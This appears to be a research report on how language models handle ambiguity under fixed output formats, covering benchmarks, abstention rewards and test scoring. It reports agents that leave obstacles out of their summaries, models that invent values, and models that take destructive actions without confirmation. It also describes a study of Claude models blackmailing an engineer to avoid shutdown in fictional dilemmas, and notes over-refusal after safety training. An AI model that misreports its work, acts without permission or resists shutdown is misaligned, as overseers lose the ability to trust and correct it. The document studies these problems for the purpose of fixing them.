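| Model | Acted on complete requests | Held back on incomplete requests | Average | Official score on the incomplete conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.4% | 78.0% | 80.7% | 32.7% |
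| Gemma 4 31B | 97.8% | 59.2% | 78.5% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.7% | 66.8% | 78.3% | 47.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.5% | 63.2% | 77.4% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 97.8% | 56.5% | 77.1% | 58.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 92.4% | 59.2% | 75.8% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 83.4% | 52.0% | 67.7% | 22.9% |

All the models could distinguish complete requests from incomplete ones to some extent, but they still tried to act on 22% to 48% of the incomplete ones. GPT-5.4 had the highest average, though the margins of error for the top six models overlap. It differed from the others mainly in being more cautious, which also made it hold back on a sixth of the complete requests.

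The official score rewards guessing. When Liu and Han added a line telling GPT-5.4 to act without asking, it attempted actions twice as often on requests with a missing value (22.8%, up from 11.4%). Its official score on those conversations rose from 31.5% to 45%. A developer who picks a model by that score could end up with one that guesses more.

A guess and an inference can look alike in these counts. If the user mentioned Boston two messages earlier, a model that fills in "Boston" has not invented anything. *UniACE* (2026) uses a language model to judge the missing-value conversations. The judge accepts asking for the value, explaining what is missing, or correctly inferring the value from context, and it marks down invented values.

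### Asking in the middle of a task

Asking a question helps only if somebody answers it. BFCL's simulated user follows a fixed script and never replies to questions. *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) replaced it with one that does. Models that asked questions gained up to four percentage points, while the rest gained nothing. The gains came from questions about missing details, because the models hardly ever asked for permission. Of 712 conversations that required a destructive action, such as deleting a file or making a payment, no model completed more than six with the user's confirmation for every such action. Labelling the tools as destructive made no measurable difference for any of the eight models tested this way.

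A developer can give the model a tool for asking questions, like the one in the Model Spec's coding example. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside tools and data, offers another way, called elicitation. The program that runs a tool can pause and send the user a short form, for example to choose which of two accounts to refund. The user can fill in the form, decline it or close it, and the program receives a different signal for each.

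With elicitation, the tool's program sends the question, not the model. The program can detect a blank account number and request it, but a plausible number filled in by the model won't trigger a request. Developers who rely on elicitation should therefore let the model leave such arguments blank, even if the tool can't run without them. Nobody will answer the form when tickets are processed overnight, so the program also needs a time limit and a queue for unanswered questions.

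### Obstacles that agents don't report

Agents often finish a task with a summary, which can also omit uncertainty. For example, when the factory agent's search returned no rows, the agent reported this in its summary as good news about the bonding station. Anyone who read only the summary would have had no reason to suspect the search.

If a refund agent couldn't open a customer's account record but reported only "refund issued", the program that writes the monthly report would count the ticket as resolved. A developer could require every summary to include a list of obstacles, even if the list is empty. The agent could still leave out a problem by returning an empty list, but a program could compare that list with a log of the tool calls that failed or returned nothing.

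## How can models be trained to handle the conflict?

Ordinary training mostly teaches a model to guess, because it gives no credit for abstaining and penalises any answer that a program can't read. Developers can change this by penalising wrong answers more than responses that flag doubt, or by rewarding accurate statements of confidence. Several teams have done so with good results, but their models always had a permitted way to express doubt. Training a model to handle formats that don't allow this requires different rewards and examples.

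### Why ordinary training favours a guess

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers often train it further with reinforcement learning. The model answers a question several times, a program scores the answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. According to Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, almost all successful uses of this method to improve reasoning give one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise. An abstention therefore earns the same as a mistake. (The leading AI companies don't document their own reward functions.)

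Suppose "unclear" is on the list of labels for the login ticket, but the company's answer key says "billing". In eight attempts, the model answers "billing" four times, "technical" twice and "unclear" twice. GRPO, a widely used training method, converts each score into an advantage:

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

The average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each "billing" gets +1 and each of the other answers gets −1, which means training discourages "unclear" as much as "technical".

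In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. This is because some answer has at least a small chance of being right, while an abstention always scores zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. Since developers compete on these benchmarks, adding a few tests that reward honesty won't change the incentive much. They make the same case against accuracy scores in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Nature, 2026).

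Format checks also discourage models from abstaining. One of the nine benchmarks, IFEval, uses a program to check whether the model followed instructions, and gives no credit for "I don't know". Training rewards can be even stricter. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, trained models to mark each answer "sure" or "unsure", but counted accuracy and honesty only if every tag was present and in order. *Honesty over Accuracy* began its maths training with a short run that gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a format error. Under that rule, a model that writes "Neither label fits this ticket" scores lower than one that picks the wrong label.

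### When breaking the format pays

Suppose instead that a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L. If the best guess has a chance p of being right, its expected score is

p − L(1 − p) = (1 + L)p − L.

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which means

p > L/(1 + L).

This is Chow's rule with points in place of costs. It assumes that the model can abstain inside the format. If the list contains only "billing" and "technical", the model can abstain only by breaking the format, which loses F points. Breaking then pays when −F is greater than (1 + L)p − L, or

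p < (L − F)/(1 + L).

| Penalty for a wrong answer (L) | Penalty for a format break (F) | With an escape value, answer if p is above | Without one, break the format if p is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Never |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | Never |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 9 | 9 | 0.90 | Never |

The fourth row matches the earlier costs of $20 for a silent error, $2 for a flag and $6 for a format break. A right guess saves $2 compared with a flag, so one point is worth $2. A wrong guess costs $18 more than a flag, or nine points, and a format break costs $4 more, or two points. The last row applies if nobody reads the error log.

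For a model to learn to break the format when it should, the penalty for breaking it has to be smaller than the penalty for a wrong answer. In the medical training in *Honesty over Accuracy*, an answer that the program couldn't parse lost 1.5L, so breaking the format always scored worse than guessing, whatever the value of L. That did little harm because the model could always choose "I don't know". A developer who copied the rule but removed that option would train the model to guess every time.

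Ambiguity causes a further problem because p is the chance that the answer key agrees with the model. If the key records only the majority label, a model can learn that "billing" is always marked right for tickets like the login one and give that answer however large L is. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of an error doesn't cover ambiguity, such as when a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobiles. To teach a model to flag ambiguous tickets, the company would have to count "unclear" as a right answer whenever annotators mark both labels as reasonable.

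### Penalising wrong answers

*Honesty over Accuracy* calls its version of this reward Reinforced Hesitation. In one experiment, the researchers trained five copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on hard competition maths problems, each with a different penalty. The table shows how each copy did on 2,538 other problems.

| Penalty (L) | Confidence needed to answer | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
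| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% |

A penalty of 1 nearly halved the wrong answers and reduced right answers by less than one percentage point. Higher penalties reduced right answers much more. Lowering wrong answers from 5.2% to 2.8% also lowered right answers by 19 percentage points.

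The models mostly abstained on the right problems. The copy trained with L = 1 usually abstained on 154 problems, and the copy trained without a penalty got only 34% of those right. The copy trained with L = 10 usually abstained on 878, of which the unpenalised copy got 75% right. Abstaining on these was still correct under the reward, since 75% is well below the 91% needed to justify answering, though a user might call it over-flagging.

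A large enough penalty can stop a model from answering at all. A smaller model trained on logic puzzles learned to abstain on every puzzle at L = 20. On medical exam questions, the copy trained with L = 10 abstained more than 99% of the time. Abstaining was reasonable given the reward, because even the more selective copies never got more than 87% of their answers right.

The medical questions are the closest of these tests to a required enum. The model had to choose A, B, C, D or E, where E meant "I don't know". Since E was always available, the results don't show what the model would do if a developer removed it.

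The company with the ticket system might want a single model that adjusts to the stakes in each prompt. The researchers tried this on the maths problems by varying the penalty during training and stating it in the prompt. The model's abstention rate rose with the stated penalty, but by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separately trained copies. It behaved much like a model trained on the average penalty.

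### Rewarding accurate confidence

A developer can also train the model to give its best guess along with an accurate confidence figure. Damani and colleagues used the reward

reward = c − (q − c)²,

where q is the stated confidence, and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q equals p, and it is then p². A model can't gain by overstating its confidence, and it does best by choosing the likeliest answer.

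Suppose the answer key for each ticket comes from one random annotator, so "billing" is right 55% of the time. Answering "billing" with 55% confidence earns 0.30 on average, compared with 0.10 for "billing" with 100% confidence and 0.20 for "technical" with 45% confidence. Rewarding calibration alone would not work, because a model could get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence.

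Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions that normally require two paragraphs of evidence. They removed one paragraph from a third of the questions and both from another third. The model still had to answer, so the confidence field was the natural place to show that evidence was missing. The table compares the trained model with the original and with one trained on right-or-wrong rewards. A calibration error of 0 is perfect.

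| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Calibration error on six other datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Reward with confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The confidence reward almost eliminated the calibration error on the kind of question used in training, with little loss of accuracy. On other kinds of questions, it halved the error compared with ordinary training, but confidence and accuracy still differed by 21 percentage points. That gap is too large for a company to use the confidence scores without checking them on its own tickets.

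The model wrote an analysis of its own uncertainty before giving its confidence score. Damani and colleagues found that omitting this analysis cut the length of the output by more than half and raised the calibration error on HotpotQA only to 0.09. A ticket system could therefore give short answers and keep most of the benefit.

An and Xu's "sure" and "unsure" tags are a simpler kind of confidence field. During training, the model answered each question ten times. It earned a reward for tagging an answer "sure" if at least five of the ten answers, including that one, had the same meaning, and for tagging it "unsure" otherwise. A separate reward for accuracy discouraged the model from repeating the same wrong answer. The reward for consistency could backfire on the login ticket, because a model that answers "billing" all ten times would be rewarded for "sure" even though the annotators were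 almost evenly split.

*Honesty over Accuracy* compared its model, which was trained to abstain, with one trained on Damani and colleagues' reward. The second model answered only if its stated confidence passed the threshold for each penalty. The two did about equally well when errors carried no penalty. At a penalty of L = 10, the confidence model answered 45% of the maths problems and got 5.7% of those wrong, while the model trained to abstain answered 66% and got 4.2% of those wrong.

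### Leaving the decision to software

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion in a more recent paper, *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*. They trained models only to answer accurately and used separate software to withhold some answers. The software estimates the confidence in each answer and compares it with a threshold that the developer can change at any time.

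Zhang and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons were unfair because the models answered different numbers of questions. One model might answer 5% of questions and get 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The second might also reach 99% if it gave only its most confident answers. They therefore compared the models' error rates when each answered the same number of questions.

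TruthRL trains models to abstain by giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. One analysis found that about 84% of the questions on which the trained model abstained were ones the original model had got wrong. Measuring how well several sampled answers agreed in meaning was an equally good way to choose which of the original model's answers to withhold. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers, so ordinary accuracy training might provide it too.

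Zhang and colleagues tested this on three open models and three sets of trivia-style questions. Their best version estimated confidence with a probe of the model's internal activations. Its average error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than those of two other methods for training abstention. The lead over TruthRL came entirely from one model, Qwen3-8B, and TruthRL did slightly better on average on the other two. The main reason to use outside software is therefore control over how often the model answers, more than accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, the share of questions it answered changed by less than five points in eight of nine settings.

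The disagreement with *Honesty over Accuracy* may come from different measures of confidence. That paper used the percentage the model stated, while Zhang and colleagues used probes and repeated sampling. The tasks also differed, with one involving long mathematical reasoning and the other factual recall.

In the ticket system, the model could always return a label in the required form, and outside software could change doubtful labels to "unclear" before anything reads them. The model would then never have to choose between following the format and signaling uncertainty. But Zhang and colleagues trained their probe to tell right answers from wrong ones, and that kind of confidence is a poor guide to ambiguity. A company could instead train a probe on tickets that annotators had marked as fitting both labels, though this would require access to the model's internals, which commercial interfaces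 rarely provide.

None of these experiments tested a strict schema with no place to express doubt. Zhang and colleagues' models answered factual questions without a schema. The other methods used light formats, such as tags or a boxed answer. An and Xu's models answered immediately, while the others reasoned freely first.

### What the training examples could look like

Training on the conflict itself would require examples that show the same input with and without an escape value. The table gives a possible target for each version. This design is a proposal, though researchers have tried parts of it.

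| Input | Target with an escape value | Target without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I was charged twice this month." Labels: billing, technical | `billing` | `billing` |
| "I was charged for a plan I can't log in to." Same labels | `unclear` | `billing` |
| "I'm finished with this account until March." Labels: close, keep | `unclear` | `keep` |
| Untranscribed call, with a required text field for a customer quote | `null` | A note in the field that no transcript exists |
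| Two mislabelled blood samples, with records that don't identify either. Labels: A, B | `unclear` | A sentence explaining why neither answer is safe |

The pairs are meant to teach the model to check what the format allows. If "unclear" appeared only with difficult tickets, the model could learn to associate the word with difficulty and ignore the schema. It might then write "unclear" where the schema doesn't allow it.

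The first row is a control. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, showed why controls matter with CoCoNot, an early dataset of requests that a model should not simply carry out. Ai2's *Broadening the scope of noncompliance* (2024) reports that GPT-4 and other leading models of the time complied with as many as 30% of the requests in some categories. When a request left out necessary information, they tended to assume what the user meant. Training an open model on suitable responses helped, but such training can make a model refuse harmless requests that look like bad ones, such as "How to break into the car detailing business?"

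Ai2 reduced this over-refusal by adding pairs of similar requests, where the model should refuse only one, and training it to prefer the right response to each. CoCoNot covers ordinary chat, where the model can explain itself in prose. A version for tickets could pair the login ticket with "I was charged for a plan I can't find in the menu, please refund me", which also mentions two problems but asks for only one thing.

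Other rows would vary the stakes. The same two-label ticket could come with a statement that a person reads every reply the program can't parse, so breaking the format would do little harm. With L = 9 and F = 2, the best response to the login ticket changes from "billing" to a short explanation. For the blood samples, a wrong match does so much harm that even a large penalty for breaking the format would not justify a guess.

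The weak response to stated penalties in *Honesty over Accuracy* suggests that a single model may not learn to make these distinctions. That experiment gave the stakes only as a number. A description such as "the program deletes the account when it receives 'close'" might be easier to learn from and is closer to what a real prompt would contain.

The reward also has to favour the targets. If "unclear" scores 0 and the answer key lists one correct label for the login ticket, a model that learns the key will score higher by guessing. The developer could give 1 for the listed target in each case, 0 for a flag on a clear ticket, and a penalty for a wrong label. *Honesty over Accuracy* describes Abstain-R1, a method that rewards a model for abstaining on questions that the given information can't settle, and also for correctly saying what is missing. A schema could include a reason code to hold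 that clarification.

### Would the training carry over to an unfamiliar schema?

A company that uses one schema can train its model on that schema, but developers will give a general assistant formats that its training set didn't contain. PhantomFill found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented a mood for a crowd but never for a customer, which is a reason to be cautious about assuming that training on some formats will carry over to others.

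Some evidence suggests that trained caution carries over to new subjects. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, the model trained with L = 5 on short medical questions answered 7% of them and got 87% of those right. On much longer questions about patients, which it had not seen in training, it answered 6% and got 86% of those right.

Other methods carried over less well to new subjects. An and Xu tested R-Tuning, which trains a model on examples of questions it should and shouldn't answer. After R-Tuning on one set of facts, Llama 3 8B answered 15% of science exam questions correctly, down from 65%, mostly because it had begun to abstain on questions it used to get right. With An and Xu's own reward, it answered 52% correctly. R-Tuning did better on the original dataset, though, so a developer who tested only on that dataset would have picked the method that generalised worse. All these tests changed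 the subject but kept the same way of expressing doubt.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to stop Claude models from behaving badly in fictional dilemmas, where a model might, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar cases in which the assistant behaved well cut the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the training responses also discussed the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3%.

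They also tried conversations in which a *user* faced a dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations improved the model as much as 85 million tokens of cases resembling the test, and the model did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When they left out the final step, in which Claude rewrote each response to follow its constitution more closely, the rate of bad behaviour was 19%.

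By analogy, thousands of tickets labelled "unclear" might teach a model to use that word for tickets and little else. A one-word answer also has no room for reasons, so they would have to come from the model's working before the answer or from separate conversations about formats. In one, a developer could ask whether two labels are enough for a support queue, and the assistant could explain what happens to tickets that fit both. In another, a manager could ask what a count of billing complaints means. Kutasov and colleagues studied ethical choices, not formats, so it is an open question whether such conversations would change what the model puts in a required field.

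More varied training data might also help. Kutasov and colleagues found that adding descriptions of tools the model didn't need, along with more varied system prompts, substantially reduced bad behaviour in the dilemmas. For schemas, the equivalent would be to vary the field names, the number of labels and the wording of the escape value, so that the model learns that "unknown", null and "needs_review" can all mean the same thing.

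Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct training sensible for narrow problems. The company with one ticket schema has such a problem, so it could train a model on its own tickets and accept that what the model learns may not apply elsewhere.

In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues trained models on documents discussing the principles the models were meant to follow, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on the same examples could adopt different values if the earlier documents differed. A model rewarded for labelling difficult tickets "unclear" might learn to report real doubt or to avoid difficult tickets. Training it first on documents explaining that the label exists to get a customer's problem to someone who can resolve it could make the first outcome more likely.

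## How can this behaviour be tested?

A good test would give a model the same ambiguous question with several required answer formats and measure separately how often it guesses, flags its doubt or breaks the format. Existing benchmarks cover parts of this. Tests of abstention mostly let models answer in prose, while tests of structured output mostly require values that the input contains.

### What existing tests leave out

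In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, then compared every field of the answer with the correct value, which they say is "already present in the provided context". Most of the models returned valid JSON for more than 95% of the ordinary texts, but the best model got 83% of the values right. The best scores were 67% on scanned documents and 24% on meeting transcripts. The benchmark therefore detects silent errors, but only on questions that have an answer.

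In *LLMStructBench*, Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026) made the same choice. They tested 22 models on 995 messages, including 199 IT support tickets, and checked by hand that the messages contained all the required information.

Both scoring systems would reward guessing if someone reused them on unclear input. Singh and colleagues give no credit for content to an answer that breaks the schema. Suppose a schema has fields for a film director's name, their nationality, which must be text, and whether they are alive. A model that gets the other two fields right scores 0.67 if it guesses the nationality wrongly, but 0 if it returns null for the nationality, because null breaks the schema.

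To compare prompts, Tenckhoff and colleagues deducted 1 point for a wrong value, 2 for a missing value and 15 for an answer the program couldn't use. These deductions make sense only because every message contains the answer, so a blank is always a failure to find it. In the earlier ticket example, a silent error cost $20 and a flag cost $2, so that company would want to deduct much more for a wrong value than for a missing one.

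Their results also show how enforcing a schema affects blanks. When DeepSeek-R1 14B had only instructions in the prompt, 7.7% of its faulty answers left out a value. When the software also enforced the schema, that share fell to 0.5%, but the number of flawless answers fell from 433 to 364. On real tickets, leaving a value blank would sometimes be correct, and a benchmark without unanswerable fields can't measure how many correct blanks are lost when the schema is enforced.

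AbstentionBench has many unanswerable questions, but Kirichenko and colleagues let the models answer in prose, and those results may not carry over to fixed formats. In *VisionTrap* (2025), a test of unanswerable questions about images, GPT-4o abstained on 57% of one group of questions with a list of options and 89% without one.

A few newer benchmarks come closer. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), which tests data extraction from PDFs, distinguishes leaving a value out from inventing one. *MInfoVisQA* (2026), which covers charts and tables, includes a JSON prompt that lets the model answer "UNANSWERABLE". Shan and colleagues and Pramono and colleagues also used JSON formats that let the model express doubt. Usman removed that option, but only for cases of missing evidence. No published benchmark seems to remove it for ambiguous wording and borderline cases.

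### Building the test

A tester could start with four kinds of ticket, all with the labels "billing" and "technical":

- a clear ticket, such as "I was charged twice this month";
- an ambiguous one, such as "My account is off";
- one with missing evidence, such as a call that nobody transcribed;
- a borderline case, such as "The checkout page froze and charged me twice".

Each unclear ticket needs a clear version that differs as little as possible. For "My account is off", the clear version could be "My account balance is off". Without clear tickets, a model that flagged everything would get a perfect score. Some clear tickets should also lack a detail that doesn't matter. Shan and colleagues removed evidence from product questions, and 1,720 remained answerable while 242 did not. Another 370 also contained a conflict. A model that flags every blank field would do badly on the answerable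 questions.

Next, the tester would put every ticket into five formats without changing the question:

1. free prose;
2. one of the two labels and nothing else;
3. one of the two labels or "unclear";
4. one of the two labels plus a text field for a note;
5. one of the two labels under constrained decoding.

The third format should have a second version in which a meaningless word replaces "unclear". Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) show why in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*. They gave three models logic problems whose answers were all "true" or "false". When they added "unknown" as an option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Offering random words such as "Cerulean" instead had nearly the same effect. One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

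Ling and colleagues conclude that the models abstained on problems they could solve. Without the option to abstain, the models got about 66% of those problems right, but random guessing would get 50%. If the models guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they could solve only about a third of the problems, so some of the abstentions may have been sensible.

The tester should also repeat each question in each format to measure how often the verdict changes by chance. In *ClinEdge* (2026), a benchmark of real patient cases, seven models answered six questions both as multiple choice and in free text. The verdict changed between pass and fail in 16 of the 42 comparisons. In ten of those the model passed only in free text, and in six only in multiple choice, so neither format was clearly easier. *ClinEdge* treats the changes as proof that format matters, but a model can also change its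 answer when asked the same question twice in the same format.

Finally, the tester would vary who reads the output and how serious an error would be. The tester could write one version of the prompt in which an agent reads each label and can transfer the ticket, and another in which a program acts on the label immediately. Each version could come with minor or serious consequences for a mistake.

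Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tried something similar with exam questions that included images. When the prompt described consequences for wrong answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on 41.7% of the unanswerable questions, up from 1.2%, while its accuracy on answerable questions barely changed. The effect was much larger than other researchers got by stating penalties as numbers. But the standard prompt did not explicitly invite the model to abstain, so the new wording may have worked partly by reminding it that it could. A cleaner test would mention that option in both prompts and change only the consequences described for wrong answers.

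Four kinds of ticket, five formats, two readers and two costs make 80 combinations. Collecting 40 answers for each combination would mean 3,200 answers per model, not counting repeats.

### Scoring the responses

The score has to depend on both the ticket and the response, because a bare label can be a good answer to one kind of ticket and a serious error on another.

| Response | Clear ticket | Ambiguous wording | Missing evidence | Borderline case |
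| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bare label | Right, or a silent error | Acceptable if it fits a reasonable reading, but a missed flag if "unclear" was available | Silent error | Right if informed people accept the label |
| In-format flag | Over-flagging | Right | Right | Acceptable |
| Format break | Failure | Honest, but a separate count | Honest, but a separate count | Honest, but a separate count |

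Madhusudhan and colleagues would disagree with the last column. They require abstention whenever several answers are equally defensible, so they would mark "billing" wrong for the ticket about the frozen checkout page. That rule suits an exam, where a question should have one answer, but a company with two queues has to send the ticket somewhere, and either label may serve it well. The tester should choose the rule before seeing any results.

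Recording the model's reason for a flag also helps, because a model might return "unclear" because a ticket is short, without detecting that the ticket has two readings. Shan and colleagues report that the model that chose the right option most often in EviBench, 86.8% of the time, correctly identified the state of the evidence in only 38.5% of cases.

### One score can hide three different models

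Suppose three models each label 100 clear tickets and 100 with missing evidence, and "unclear" is one of the allowed labels. The results below are invented. The score is the share of the 200 tickets that received a correct label or a justified "unclear".

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silent errors (missing evidence) | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| In-format flags (missing evidence) | 60% | 100% | 60% |
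| Format breaks (missing evidence) | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Over-flagging (clear tickets) | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Combined score | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Cost at the earlier prices | $920 | $280 | $360 |

All three models score 80%, but Model A costs more than three times as much as Model B because each of its 40 invented labels costs $20. Model B wastes reviewers' time on clear tickets. Model C depends on somebody reading the error log. If nobody does and each lost ticket also costs $20, Model C costs as much as Model A.

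Published scores can also hide differences between models. Tenckhoff and colleagues average a score for individual fields with a score for whole documents. Gemma3 1B got 0.89 for fields and 0.10 for documents, while Phi3.5 got 0.95 and 0.03, and both have a combined score of 0.49. Phi3.5 was better at finding values but returned fewer usable documents.

Pramono and colleagues designed a combined score that a model can't raise by always abstaining:

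score = accuracy × max(0, correct abstention rate − false abstention rate)

The formula rightly gives zero to a model that abstains equally often on answerable and unanswerable questions. But it gives the same score, 0.199, to Gemini 3.1 Pro and to Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning, even though Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more questions correctly and Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained more often when it should have. Pramono and colleagues also publish the separate rates, which a developer needs to choose between the two models.

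### When the answer key has only one label

An answer key that lists only the most common label would mark "technical" wrong for the login ticket, even though 45% of annotators chose it.

Suppose the company asks 100 annotators to mark every label they find reasonable. Twenty mark only "billing", 10 mark only "technical" and 70 mark both. If all 100 must then pick one label and the 70 divide evenly, the result is the familiar 55–45 split in favour of "billing". The company can turn these judgments into three answer keys.

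| Answer key | Credit for "billing" | Credit for "technical" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most common label | 1 | 0 |
| Share of annotators who picked the label | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Any label that at least half find reasonable | 1 | 1 |

The set of acceptable labels suits the ticket queue, since 90 annotators accept "billing" and 80 accept "technical", and a model that alternated between the two would sort tickets no better. The shares are more useful if the company wants to predict how often its agents will disagree. The company could run the model many times and compare the spread of its answers with the annotators' split.

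The set of acceptable labels also depends on where the company puts the threshold, which Guerdan and colleagues describe as a policy decision. If the threshold is so low that every label counts as acceptable, the ticket can't be used to test whether the model chose well, though it can still be used to test whether the model flagged its doubt or broke the format.

Shan and colleagues use sets to score citations. When different combinations of sources could support an answer, they compare the model's citations with each accepted combination and keep the best match. Exact matching can be unfair even when nobody disagrees about the answer. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark marks "First of December" wrong when the answer key has "December 1st".

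### When a language model is the judge

Researchers often use another language model to score the answers, and they check this judge against human ratings. Guerdan and colleagues found that the usual check can lead researchers to choose a poor judge when more than one rating is valid. They had five commercial models rate whether online comments were toxic. The judge chosen by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one chosen by allowing for several valid ratings.

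People and models can settle the same ambiguity differently when they have to pick one answer. Suppose human raters and a judge model both rate "toxic" and "not toxic" as reasonable labels for a rude comment. If the raters tend to pick "toxic" and the judge picks "not toxic", the judge looks wrong even though it agrees with them that either label is reasonable.

Judge models that detect abstention have the same kind of format constraint as the models they score. Kirichenko and colleagues instruct their judge to decide whether an answer is an abstention and to reply with "a single word 'Yes' or 'No'". Their human annotators had a third option, partial abstention.

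Pramono and colleagues adapted this method, but their prompt counts a reply as an answer if it hedges and still commits to one. The table shows how each prompt would classify possible replies about the login ticket.

| Reply | Kirichenko and colleagues | Pramono and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Billing." | Answer | Answer |
| "Probably billing, but it could also be technical." | Abstention | Answer |
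| "Billing if the charge matters most, technical if the login does." | Abstention | Abstention |
| "Neither label fits." | Abstention | Abstention |

A model that always gave the second reply would have an abstention rate of 100% under one prompt and 0% under the other. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) widens the definition further by counting "making assumptions" as a sign of abstention. Under its prompt, the reply "Billing, assuming the charge is the main complaint" could count as declining to answer.

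For this step, Madhusudhan and colleagues search the answer for phrases that indicate abstention instead of using a judge. The search takes little compute and is repeatable, but it could count "I don't know why the login failed, but this is billing" as an abstention if "I don't know" is one of the phrases.

A better prompt would ask the judge separately whether the reply commits to a label, whether it expresses doubt and whether it says what is unclear. Researchers could then apply either definition to the same data. If an answer contains only a label from a closed list, ordinary code can score it without a judge.

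Judges also make mistakes. The judge in AbstentionBench agreed with the human labels 88% of the time, caught 83% of the abstentions and had a precision of 86%, which together imply that it mistook roughly one ordinary answer in eleven for an abstention. It could therefore report some abstentions for a model that never abstains. Its prompt also states whether the model *should* have abstained, which might influence its verdict on whether the model did.

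### What zero errors in 40 trials means

When Usman gave GPT-5.5 an escape value, it invented nothing in 40 trials, but the 95% confidence interval still runs from 0% to 9%.

If a model invents answers at a true rate of p, its chance of passing the test with no invented answers in 40 independent trials is (1 − p)⁴⁰. That chance is 45% for a true rate of 2%, 13% for 5% and about 2% for 9%. If the company had 1,000 similar tickets, a rate of 9% would mean about 90 silent errors.

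For a test with no errors in n trials, the upper end of the interval that Usman uses is

3.84 / (n + 3.84).

With 40 trials this is 8.8%. To bring it down to 1%, the tester needs about 380 trials without a single error.

Small samples also make it hard to rank models. Claude Opus 4.8 invented an answer in 9% of its 53 trials with an escape value, and its interval runs from 4% to 20%. That overlaps GPT-5.5's interval, so the difference between the two models could be due to chance.

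More answers help only if they cover more tickets. The 42 comparisons in *ClinEdge* come from six patient scenarios, and one scenario about the neck accounts for six of the ten changes in favour of free text. Similarly, 380 answers to the login ticket would give a precise error rate for that ticket but almost no information about how the model handles other tickets.
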